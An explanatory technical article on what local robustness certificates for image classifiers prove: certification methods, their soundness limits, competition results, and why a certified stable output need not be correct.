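# What local robustness certificates establish about the correctness of perceptual classifications

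## Local robustness, certificates and the question of correctness

A classifier is a program that sorts pictures or other inputs into named classes. A local robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of one particular input. Researchers developed these certificates after finding that changes too small to see could flip the answers of otherwise accurate classifiers. They recommend them for uses where a flipped answer could hurt someone, such as recognising road signs from a moving car. A certificate does not establish that the classifier's answer is right or that the car is safe.

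### Pictures, classifiers and adversarial examples

A digital picture is a list of numbers. Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, use photographs of German traffic signs, some only 30 by 30 pixels. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each from 0 to 255, so a photograph of that size becomes a vector of 30 × 30 × 3 = 2,700 numbers. Other authors rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, which changes only the figures they quote. A classifier is a function from such vectors to class names, 43 of them for the German signs. It normally computes a score for each class and returns the highest-scoring class. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which are functions with up to millions of adjustable parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the outputs mostly agree with the labels people have given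 to example pictures.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that optimisation can find barely visible changes to a correctly classified picture that make a network misclassify it. They named the altered pictures adversarial examples. Stronger attacks defeated many of the defences that followed. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, proposed to end this arms race with a certificate that covers every attack up to a given size, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

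Ordinary testing is a poor way to find adversarial distortions. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, the classifier still got about half right. With adversarial distortions roughly a sixteenth as large, it got none right. A tester who tries a few thousand random variations of a picture can easily miss one that causes an error, so a useful guarantee has to cover every allowed variation.

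### Distance, balls and local robustness

"Up to a given size" needs a measure of size, and two are common. The ℓ∞ distance between two pictures is the largest change in any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If three pixel values go from (24, 100, 200) to (34, 95, 200), the changes are 10, 5 and 0, so the ℓ∞ distance is 10 and the ℓ2 distance is √(100 + 25 + 0), about 11.2.

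The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances can rank the same two changes to an image in opposite orders. Brightening all 2,700 values of a small traffic-sign photograph by 10 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 10 and an ℓ2 distance of about 520. Raising a single value by 200 gives a distance of 200 under both measures. The single-value change is therefore smaller than the brightening in ℓ2 but twenty times as large in ℓ∞.

Neither measure captures what a person would notice. Raghunathan and colleagues treat the ℓ∞ bound as a proxy for "imperceptible", a word they find hard to define formally. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give a firmer reason for very small bounds in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Digital images often use 8 bits per value and so discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, and a classifier has no good reason to respond to differences too small for the format to record.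 This argument justifies a tolerance of about one step on the 0–255 scale, but not the tolerances of 10 and 15 steps that Postovan and Erașcu also try.

The ball around a picture x is the set of all pictures within distance ε of x, and ε is its radius. Under the ℓ∞ distance the ball is really a box. With ε = 10, a pixel value of 24 may become anything from 14 to 34, and every other value may move by up to 10 as well, independently. A classifier F is locally robust at x, for radius ε, if

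for every x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⟹ F(x′) = F(x).

Local robustness means that the classifier assigns every point in the ball the same class as the centre. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) define the property this way in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, and so does *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026). The formula compares the classifier's output at x with its outputs at nearby points, and does not include the true class of x.

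Some papers use a different formula under the same name. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) replaces F(x) on the right-hand side with y₀, the label of the picture. If a person supplied that label, the condition is stricter, because the output must be constant and also agree with the person. Readers therefore have to check which condition a writer means by "robust at x". Only the version with F(x) can be used for a car on the road, because nobody labels the signs as it drives.

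For one photograph, Postovan and Erașcu give the verification tool a file with 2,700 input variables, each confined between a lower and an upper bound, and 43 output variables, one score per class. The file also contains the negation of what they want to prove, which is that some other class scores at least as high as class 38. A picture that meets these conditions is a counterexample. If the tool proves that none exists, the network outputs class 38 for every input within the bounds. The computation is the same whether the 38 came from the network's own output or from a human label.

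The 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, a competition for such tools, included 45 of these problems: three photographs for each of three networks, at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. Four tools returned results, and none proved any case robust. Marabou, which had the best score, found counterexamples in 18 cases. α,β-CROWN found them in 39 but scored lower because it was penalized for three results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Yet the best of the three networks classifies 96.45% of the German test signs correctly, so high accuracy on ordinary pictures does not ensure local robustness.

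### Certificates and certifiers

A certifier is a program that takes a classifier, a picture x and a radius ε and either issues a certificate or declines to. Some programs instead compute a radius for the given picture, and that radius is called the certificate. Either way, the certificate means that the classifier is locally robust at x for the stated ε.

A certifier is sound if it approves only pictures at which the classifier is robust, and complete if it approves all such pictures. Many practical certifiers are sound but incomplete. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains that this is usually because finding exactly how well a rival class could score within the ball takes too much computation, so the certifier computes an upper bound instead. A loose bound makes some robust pictures fail the check, but never lets a fragile one pass. When an incomplete certifier does not approve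 a picture, there may be an adversarial example nearby, or the bound may be too loose.

Soundness also varies by degree. Certifiers that rely on random sampling issue certificates with a known probability of error, and Mangal and colleagues report that entries on a public leaderboard are usually expected to have at least 99.9% confidence. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) offers a faster substitute with a weaker guarantee. Averaged over many future inputs, at most a chosen share α are approved even though an attacker has flipped their class. The guarantee does not hold for each individual input or class, so a system could stay within α overall and do much worse on stop signs.

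### Stable, correct and safe

Ground truth is the function that gives each input its true class. Mangal and colleagues denote it F*, but nobody can write out its definition, and in practice human labels stand in for it. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains why this matters using Alan Turing's 1949 proof that a small program computed factorials. Turing could show that the program matched a mathematical definition of the factorial. No such definition exists for recognising a cat, and engineers train networks for the job precisely because they cannot specify it. They can specify robustness, since that takes only the classifier, a picture and a distance.

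If a sound certifier has approved a classifier at a photograph of an 80 km/h road sign for ε = 3, the classifier gives every picture in the ε = 3 box around that photograph the same class. Checking a claim of this kind requires only the classifier, the photograph and ε, and one picture in the box with a different class is enough to refute it. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) reports such a counterexample for a classifier built from decision trees, which classified an "80" sign as a "30" after a change within ε = 3.

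The output "80" is correct if the sign's class is "80". No amount of work on the classifier can settle that, because someone has to know which sign was in front of the camera. If the classifier had returned "30" for the photograph and every other image in the box, the certificate would be just as valid and would look no different.

Albarghouthi describes safety properties as requirements that a program never reach a bad state, with the task determining what counts as bad. For a car, that might be a collision. Whether the car avoids one depends on the classifier, but also on the software that first locates the sign in the camera image (a step that Postovan and Erașcu set aside), the controller that chooses a speed, the brakes, the road surface and other drivers. A car can classify the 80 sign correctly and still drive too fast for ice, or mistake it for a 30 and come to no harm because it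 is already moving slowly behind a lorry.

Authors move easily between these claims. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* defines verification as proof that the output does not change, and a few lines later justifies it by the need for assurance that "the model will not fail". But an unchanged output is correct only if the original output was correct. Mangal and colleagues, who defend certification, are more careful. They call it a relatively unexplored question whether a robust model makes the larger system safe and correct.

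In the October 2026 tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues, who build certifiable networks, write that their definition of certification establishes "that a prediction is *stable*, not that it is *correct*". If a model is confidently wrong at x, they add, the certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong in a neighbourhood of x. Certifying correctness would require ground truth at the moment of use, and in their view no current approach comes close. Their main point holds, but "confidently" slightly overstates the guarantee, because the certificate fixes only which class wins, and the winner's lead may shrink to almost nothing at the edge of the ball. Confident errors can be common. In one experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network misclassified 89.4% of a set of adversarial digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

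Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input. It is locally robust everywhere, at any radius, and nearly useless. They also object to the common description of a certified radius as the distance within which no adversarial example exists. The radius bounds the distance to the nearest change of class, and if a picture is wrongly classified, that change may correct the error.

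Albarghouthi introduces the robustness check as a way "to make sure that c is not an adversarial image", where c is the picture under test. Cullen and colleagues deny that a certificate can show this, because adversarial images can themselves pass. Both are partly right, depending on the size of the attack. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of the 80 sign so that the classifier returns "30", and the certifier examines the altered picture. If the original lies within ε of the altered picture, the ball being checked contains two pictures with different classes, so a sound certifier must decline. Approval at ε = 3 therefore rules out that an attacker limited to changes of 3 flipped the answer. But an attacker who can make changes of 10 may move the picture well inside a region classified as "30" and win approval there. Even with the weaker attacker, approval shows only that the answer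 matches the one for the original photograph, which may already have been wrong.

Researchers use labelled test images to measure correctness alongside robustness. They report certified accuracy, the share of labelled test inputs that the classifier gets right and that also pass the certifier at ε. In an early example, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network that misclassified 4.2% of unaltered handwritten digits, and proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1, on a 0–1 scale, could raise the error above 35%. That error is measured against the labels. Once a system is in use, its inputs have no labels, so *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses a measure of stability alone for this setting. For a patch of a medical image that a network has marked as a polyp, it computes how strong an attack must be to change at least 90% of the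 pixel classes in the patch. A doctor can use this to judge how resistant the classification is to attack, but not whether a polyp is present.

Inferring "safe" from "certified" therefore takes several steps. The first is from the certifier's approval to the output being the same throughout the ball, and the second is from there to the output being correct throughout the ball. The third is from correctness on certified test pictures to correctness on new pictures and in physical scenes, and the last is from there to the vehicle being safe. A sound certifier secures the first step. The second also requires that the classifier was right at the centre (initial correctness) and that the true class does not change within the ball (truth proximity). The later steps need further premises.

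## How certificates are computed and when they can be wrong

Even if pixel values must be whole numbers, the ε = 3 box around a 30-by-30 photograph contains more than 10^2,281 pictures, so no program can try them all. Certifiers instead analyze the network's arithmetic. They differ in how exact the analysis is and how long it takes.

A network with two inputs is small enough to check by hand. It computes

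h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), s = h₁ − 2h₂,

and answers "stop" if the score s is positive. ReLU, a very common operation in neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. At x = (0.6, 0.5) the network gets h₁ = 1.1, h₂ = 0.1 and s = 0.9, so it answers "stop". The certifier has to find out whether s stays positive when each input may move by up to ε.

### Complete verification

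A complete verifier takes the network, x and ε. Given enough time, it returns either a proof of local robustness or a counterexample. It can do this for ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear.

Take ε = 0.2, so that x₁ runs from 0.4 to 0.8 and x₂ from 0.3 to 0.7. The sum x₁ + x₂ is positive everywhere in this box, so h₁ is simply x₁ + x₂. The difference x₁ − x₂ can have either sign, which leaves two cases:

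- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and s = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.7.
- If x₁ > x₂, then s = x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ − x₂) = 3x₂ − x₁. Its smallest value is 3 × 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.1, at the corner (0.8, 0.3).

The score is positive in both cases, so the network is locally robust at x for ε = 0.2. The same calculation for other radii gives a minimum score of 0.9 − 4ε, so the answer "stop" holds for every ε below 0.225.

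Larger networks can be split into cases in the same way, but the number of cases can double with every ReLU whose input may be positive or negative. Ten such ReLUs give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 10^90. Brau and colleagues note that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm for NP-complete problems avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

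Practical tools reduce the work with a strategy called branch and bound. They try a quick, inexact bound on the whole problem, and if it fails they split the problem in two, for example by the sign of one ReLU's input, and try again on each half. The quick bound settles many of these smaller problems, so the tool rarely has to visit every case, although the running time is still exponential in the worst case.

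### Bound propagation

The cheap bound usually comes from bound propagation. The program takes the same network, x and ε, and carries a lower and an upper limit for every quantity through the network, layer by layer. At the end it has a lower limit on the score, and it approves the point if that limit is positive. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, costs about as much as classifying the picture twice. For the small network it gives these results:

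| Quantity | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| x₂ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.9 to 1.3 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.1 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.9 to 1.3 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| h₂ | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Computed lower bound on s | 0.9 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.3 |
| True minimum of s | 0.5 | 0.1 |

At ε = 0.1 the bound is positive, so the program certifies the point. At ε = 0.2 the bound is negative, so the program does not certify it, although the case-by-case calculation showed that the point is robust.

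The interval bound is too low because the method lets h₁ and h₂ vary independently. In the ε = 0.2 box, h₁ falls to 0.7 only when x₁ = 0.4, and h₂ rises to 0.5 only when x₁ = 0.8, so no single input does both. For this network the bound is 0.9 − 6ε, so the method certifies radii below 0.15 and misses a third of the true range. In deeper networks the error can accumulate from layer to layer.

A more careful version keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. Where a ReLU's input may have either sign, the program replaces the ReLU with a straight line that lies above it. At ε = 0.2 the line for h₂ runs from (−0.3, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), so h₂ ≤ 0.625(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1875. Putting this into the formula for s gives

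s ≥ 2.25x₂ − 0.25x₁ − 0.375,

and the right-hand side is never less than 0.1 in the box. This bound certifies the point, and here it happens to equal the true minimum. In larger networks the straight lines usually leave some slack, which is why tools combine them with splitting.

### The Lipschitz margin

A network's Lipschitz constant L limits how far its scores can move for a given change in the input. If the input moves by a distance ε, the vector of scores moves by at most Lε. A certifier that knows L can therefore turn the gap between the best and second-best score into a radius. Brau and colleagues state the result for any ℓp distance:

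R = (best score − second-best score) / (L · 2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The factor 2^(1/q) allows for the winner's score falling while the runner-up's rises. Under the ℓ∞ distance, q is 1 and the factor is 2, since each score can move by Lε. Under the ℓ2 distance, q is 2 and the factor is √2, because the two changes, taken together as a vector, can have an ℓ2 length of at most Lε.

The score s of the small network is already a difference between two classes, so the factor is not needed. Moving both inputs by ε can change s by at most 4ε, so L = 4 under the ℓ∞ distance and R = 0.9/4 = 0.225, which is the true radius. For a real network L is hard to find, and a quick estimate multiplies the constants of the separate layers. Here the constants are 2 for the first layer and 3 for the second, so the estimate of L is 6 and the radius shrinks to 0.9/6 = 0.15, the same as with intervals.

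Brau and colleagues write that the product estimate is typically far too pessimistic for networks trained in the ordinary way. Designers who want Lipschitz certificates therefore build the network from layers whose Lipschitz constants are at most 1, and train it to produce large gaps between scores. After training, computing a certificate takes one pass through the network and one division.

Leino (2023) proves in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that, for ReLU networks and the ℓ2 distance, even an exact value of L leaves some robust points without a certificate. The boundary between two classes in such a network consists of flat pieces that meet at corners. The points exactly ε from a corner form a curved surface, but the points where the score gap equals εL form flat pieces, so the two surfaces cannot match.

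Leino estimates the loss by imagining a boundary made of d flat pieces that meet at right angles, and a cube of side ε on the far side of the corner. The margin test rejects every point in the cube, but only the points within ε of the corner are fragile. They fill 79% of the cube in two dimensions and, by the same formula, 0.25% in ten. In 100 dimensions, a point can lie at ten times the required distance from the boundary and still fail the test. Leino also proves that any boundary a Lipschitz network can produce can also be produced by score functions for which the margin test is exact. Those functions generally need to be curved, so he recommends smooth alternatives to ReLU.

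### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no access to the network's internals. It turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier. To classify a picture, the smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the picture, runs the base classifier on each copy and returns the class predicted most often.

The size of the majority determines the radius. Suppose the base classifier answers "stop" on one side of a flat boundary and something else on the other. If a picture lies at distance d from the boundary on the "stop" side, and the noise has standard deviation σ, a noisy copy stays on that side with probability p = Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for d gives the distance the picture would have to move before "stop" lost its majority:

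R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

A flat boundary is the worst case, so the formula holds for boundaries of any shape. The general formula is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is the probability of the leading class and p_B is that of the runner-up. With σ = 0.25 and a 99% majority, the ℓ2 radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

The exact value of p is unknown, so the program estimates it from n noisy copies and uses a cautious lower limit. It also needs a failure probability α, the chance that an unrepresentative sample makes the limit too high. If the classifier labels all n copies "stop", the lower limit is α^(1/n). With α = 0.001 and 1,000 copies, the limit is 0.993, which gives a radius of about 2.5σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ, so a hundred times as much computing increases the radius by only about half. These are the largest radii possible at those sample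 sizes, however stable the picture is. If the program runs on 10,000 pictures with α = 0.001, the expected number of invalid certificates is at most ten.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. If an engineer certifies the smoothed classifier but installs the base classifier in the car to avoid the heavy computation that voting requires at every use, the certificate guarantees nothing about the car's answers. Even if the car runs the smoothed classifier, it can only sample the noise, so its vote can occasionally differ from the one the certificate covers.

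### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The annual competition VNN-COMP best shows what verification tools can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 teams and 24 main benchmarks for the July 2026 competition. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

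Many of these problems concern controllers, power grids or sentences. On five image benchmarks α,β-CROWN had these results:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Proven | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 on ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
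| Small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The VGG16 network is by far the largest, but its 18 problems start with changes to a single pixel, which leave little to check. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller, and their designers cut layers and simplified the architecture to make verification feasible. α,β-CROWN still left more than a third of their problems unresolved at a radius of 1/255 (one step on the 0–255 scale), after the designers had removed the problems that a basic bound could settle.

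The traffic-sign problems are the 45 from the 2023 competition. At least 36 of them have counterexamples and so cannot be proved, which means better verifiers could prove at most nine.

Networks trained to be certifiable are easier to verify, but a verifier can still run out of time on them. For one of the new benchmarks, Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems on six such networks, and it ran out of time on 2,994. The timeout rate was highest, at 14.3%, for a wide CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255. α,β-CROWN certified correct answers for 60.3% of that network's test images, so the network could be both right and robust on anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6% of them.

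The competition also shows that verifiers make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. The total of 1,135 such answers combines false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples. Of these, 955 came from one early-stage tool, Agate, whose developer reports a late bug in the code that outputs counterexamples.

False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the organisers accept a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems and received full marks. The benchmark's designers had filtered out nearly every problem with a findable counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. We can't tell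 from the scores whether its 200 proofs reflect a real advance or a bug.

For this reason some benchmarks now contain problems with known answers. In one set of 60, the designers planted counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. α,β-CROWN got 59 of these right and one wrong, while another strong tool, NeuralSAT, got eight wrong. Vibecheck, which came second overall, had no wrong answers in the main track. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its record is encouraging, but it comes from testing, and nobody has proved the tool's own code correct.

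### Rounding errors

The proofs behind all four methods assume exact real numbers, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216 because the exact sum needs more digits than the format keeps. Rounding errors like this in a certifier can make the computed radius slightly larger than the true one.

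Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that an attacker can exploit the difference between exact and floating-point arithmetic. They searched just inside the edge of certified balls for inputs that changed the classifier's answer. For a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, the exact radius is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, so in theory no such input exists. They found one in more than half of the trials on random linear classifiers. On handwritten digits, the attack succeeded up to 23% of the time against a linear classifier and up to 15% against a neural network with certificates from a prominent verifier.

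In these rates, an input counts as inside the ball if ordinary software computes its distance as no greater than the radius. When Jin and colleagues required the true distance to be within the radius, the rates fell but stayed above zero. Some of the inputs they found were inside the radius by a margin that shows up only in the thirteenth decimal place. Random noise is very unlikely to produce such inputs, so the practical damage is probably small for an ordinary image classifier, but a certificate is supposed to cover deliberate attacks as well.

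Subtracting a small amount from every radius does not reliably correct for rounding error, because the error can depend on the number of input values and operations. Jin and colleagues found rounding errors from 10⁻¹³ to 10³, and could still break some certificates after subtracting 0.1 from the radius. They instead do the certifier's arithmetic with intervals. Each operation returns a range guaranteed to contain the exact result, with the lower end rounded down and the upper end rounded up, and the certifier reports the lower end of the final radius.

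Rounding also makes it harder to judge which result is right when two tools disagree. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small amount, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the input limits, and ran each one through one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points but could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but that they still depend on the software.

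### Certificates for combined classifiers

A certificate can be wrong even when the arithmetic is perfect, if the reasoning behind it has a gap. The clearest example is the cascading ensemble, which combines several classifiers in a fixed order, each with its own sound certifier. The ensemble returns the answer and certificate of the first classifier whose certifier succeeds on the picture. If none succeeds, it returns the last classifier's answer without a certificate. The design seemed to raise certified accuracy, and several research groups used it.

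Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that these certificates are unsound. Suppose a cascade of two classifiers, A and B, is given a photograph of an 80 km/h sign. A's certifier does not certify A's answer, but B's certifier certifies the answer "80", so the cascade returns "80" as certified. For another picture inside the certified ball, A's certifier may certify the answer "30". The cascade then returns "30" without running B, which would still have answered "80", as its certificate guarantees. Both certifiers were right about their own classifiers, but the cascade's answer changed inside a ball that it had certified.

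Mangal and colleagues attacked published cascades that classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. In the worst case, they found an adversarial example for 88% of the pictures that the cascade had classified correctly and certified. One cascade's certificates implied that it was both right and robust on 97% of its test set, but its accuracy under attack was 11%. In most experiments, the cascade's accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of its best single member, so combining the classifiers had made them less robust.

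Their fix is a weighted vote. If members with most of the weight are certified for the same answer, they all give that answer everywhere in the ball, so the others cannot outvote them. Whether voting also improves on the best member depends on how much the members' strengths differ and overlap. Mangal and colleagues left open how to train members for this. Running several certifiers in turn on a single classifier does not need this fix, because every approval concerns the same function.

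### The verified model and the deployed program

A certifier that reasons soundly and handles its own rounding correctly proves something about a mathematical function with real-valued inputs and weights, but the car runs a program that approximates this function on a particular chip. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the function, and practically sound if they hold for the program. It proves that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

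The result of floating-point addition can depend on the order of the terms. In the 64-bit format, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next. The value it produces may therefore fall outside a verifier's bounds, even if those bounds are correct for the exact sum. Computing the bounds with more digits does not help, because the processor still rounds its own results to fewer digits.

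Szász and colleagues used this to build networks with hidden behaviour. The networks detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their answers in a chosen environment, although the mathematical function they represent is harmless. Every verifier they tested failed to bound these networks' outputs. A dishonest supplier could in principle deliver a sign classifier that passes verification on a workstation but misreads most signs on the car's chip.

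Their networks were built to deceive, so the result does not show how often certificates fail by accident in a normally trained network. They cite other work in which changing the order of operations alone created adversarial inputs. Jin and colleagues' attacks also required no tampering with the network. Small failures therefore occur in unmodified networks, but the large failures found so far come from networks that were deliberately sabotaged.

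*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes several differences besides arithmetic between the network that is verified and the one that runs. Most verifiers read networks in an exchange format called ONNX. Converting a network to ONNX is largely manual and unverified, and the original program cannot be recovered from the ONNX file. The format does not fix the order of operations, and its documentation describes some operations only loosely. The software that later runs the network may also merge layers or switch between algorithms for the same layer to save time.

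The verified network also usually doesn't include the code that resizes and rescales the camera image. A ball around a 30-by-30 input is a different set of pictures from a ball around the original photograph, so applying the certificate to the photograph requires working out how the two sets relate.

Cordeiro and colleagues report two measurements of how much such details matter. One group repeated the same training run on different platforms and found that accuracy varied by up to 2.9 percentage points. Another measured a 6% difference across the whole image-recognition pipeline, including camera noise and image processing. These figures show that platforms differ enough to affect results, but neither measures how many certificates fail.

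Several repairs are possible, but each has a drawback. Szász and colleagues want verifiers to account for the deployment environment. Interval arithmetic can bound the program's result if engineers know which order of operations produces the most extreme value, but in most deployments they don't. Whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic removes much of the difficulty, because the order of addition doesn't affect the result as long as the numbers stay within range. Verifiers for such networks exist, but they need different methods from the mainstream tools. Engineers can also try to verify the low-level code itself, although Cordeiro and colleagues find that general software verifiers don't handle programs of this size well.

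The most promising way to catch errors in the verifier is to have it output a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. The verifier Marabou can already do this, but its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic and so is also subject to rounding errors. A second checker avoids them by using exact arithmetic, but it is slower. The VNN-COMP organisers hope eventually to require such proofs from every competitor. A checked proof would have settled the doubt about ACT's 200 transformer results, but it would apply only to the network in the ONNX file. To extend it to the car, the builder would also have to show that the chip computes the same function, or one close enough that the answer cannot change.

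## What must be added to get from an unchanged output to a correct one

The two-input network outputs "stop" when its score s is positive and "no stop" otherwise. If an engineer swaps the two labels, the arithmetic stays the same, so s is still positive throughout the ε = 0.2 box around (0.6, 0.5), and the original proof of local robustness still holds. But the network now outputs "no stop" for every point in the box. At any input, exactly one of the two versions is correct. Since both have the same certificates, no certificate can show which one is correct.

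If a classifier's 43 traffic sign classes are numbered from 0 to 42, shifting every class name by the same number of places, wrapping around from 42 to 0, gives 43 versions of the classifier, including the original. All of them have the same certified radii, because the score gaps or majorities that determine the radii don't depend on the class names. For a photograph of any of these signs, exactly one version is right. Someone who picked a version at random would have a one in 43 chance of getting the right answer, however large the certified radius.

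The argument fails if the certifier checks the output against a label from a person, because that label doesn't change when the class names are reassigned. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) allows a check against either a person's label or the network's own output. It calls local robustness "a key correctness property" and defines a robustness property as a region I of inputs paired with a class K that must have the highest score throughout I. In its worked example, K is the class that a toy network outputs for the input 0. The toy network has no task, so its answer can't be right or wrong. "Correctness" here has its usual meaning in program verification, that a program meets its specification. If K came from the network, meeting the specification is no evidence that K is the right sign.

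The constant classifier is another example. It is certified at every radius, but Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, note that its one answer can be wrong every time. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, measure robustness as the average distance to a changed prediction. They must exclude constant classifiers from this definition because no such distance exists for them.

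### Three definitions of an adversarial error

Authors disagree about what makes a changed input an adversarial example. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in the literature. They write h for the classifier and c for the ground truth (F and F* in other papers), and x and x′ for the original and changed inputs.

| Definition | x′ is an error if | Needed to check it |
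|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | The classifier |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | The classifier and the label of x |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The classifier and the label of x′ |

A certificate rules out prediction changes inside the ball. If the certifier uses a correct human label in place of h(x), the certificate rules out corrupted-instance errors. Only the error-region definition matches the ordinary meaning of a misclassified picture, and Diochnos and colleagues recommend it as the default.

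The definitions can disagree in several ways. In the table below, x is a photograph of an 80 km/h sign and x′ is a changed version of it.

| h(x) | c(x) | h(x′) | c(x′) | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 30 | 80 | yes | yes | yes |
| 30 | 80 | 30 | 80 | no | yes | yes |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 30 | no | no | yes |
| 80 | 80 | 30 | 30 | yes | yes | no |
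| 30 | 80 | 80 | 80 | yes | no | no |

The top row is the familiar adversarial example, which all three definitions count as an error. In the next row the classifier misclassifies both pictures, and a certificate can still be valid. The middle row is an invariance adversarial example, in which someone has repainted the 8 as a 3 and the classifier still outputs "80". In the last two rows the classifier gets x′ right, but a sound certifier cannot certify any ball around x that contains x′. Changes of three steps per pixel cannot turn an 8 into a 3, so the two rows with a repainted sign matter only for larger radii or other kinds of data.

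Wang and colleagues note that researchers usually can't measure the error region, because they have no labels for the changed inputs. A team can label 10,000 test photographs, but not every picture in even one box. Wang and colleagues therefore use the corrupted-instance definition. Diochnos and colleagues accept such substitutes as approximations, provided that authors distinguish them from what they approximate.

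Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, give a reason to define robustness without the true label when training a network. Their training objective is a weighted sum of two penalties, one for wrong answers and one for unstable ones. If the stability penalty also refers to the true label, it also applies when the network is stable but wrong, and the engineer can no longer tell what each weight controls. Keeping the penalties separate is sensible for training, but it means that the stability penalty contributes nothing to correctness.

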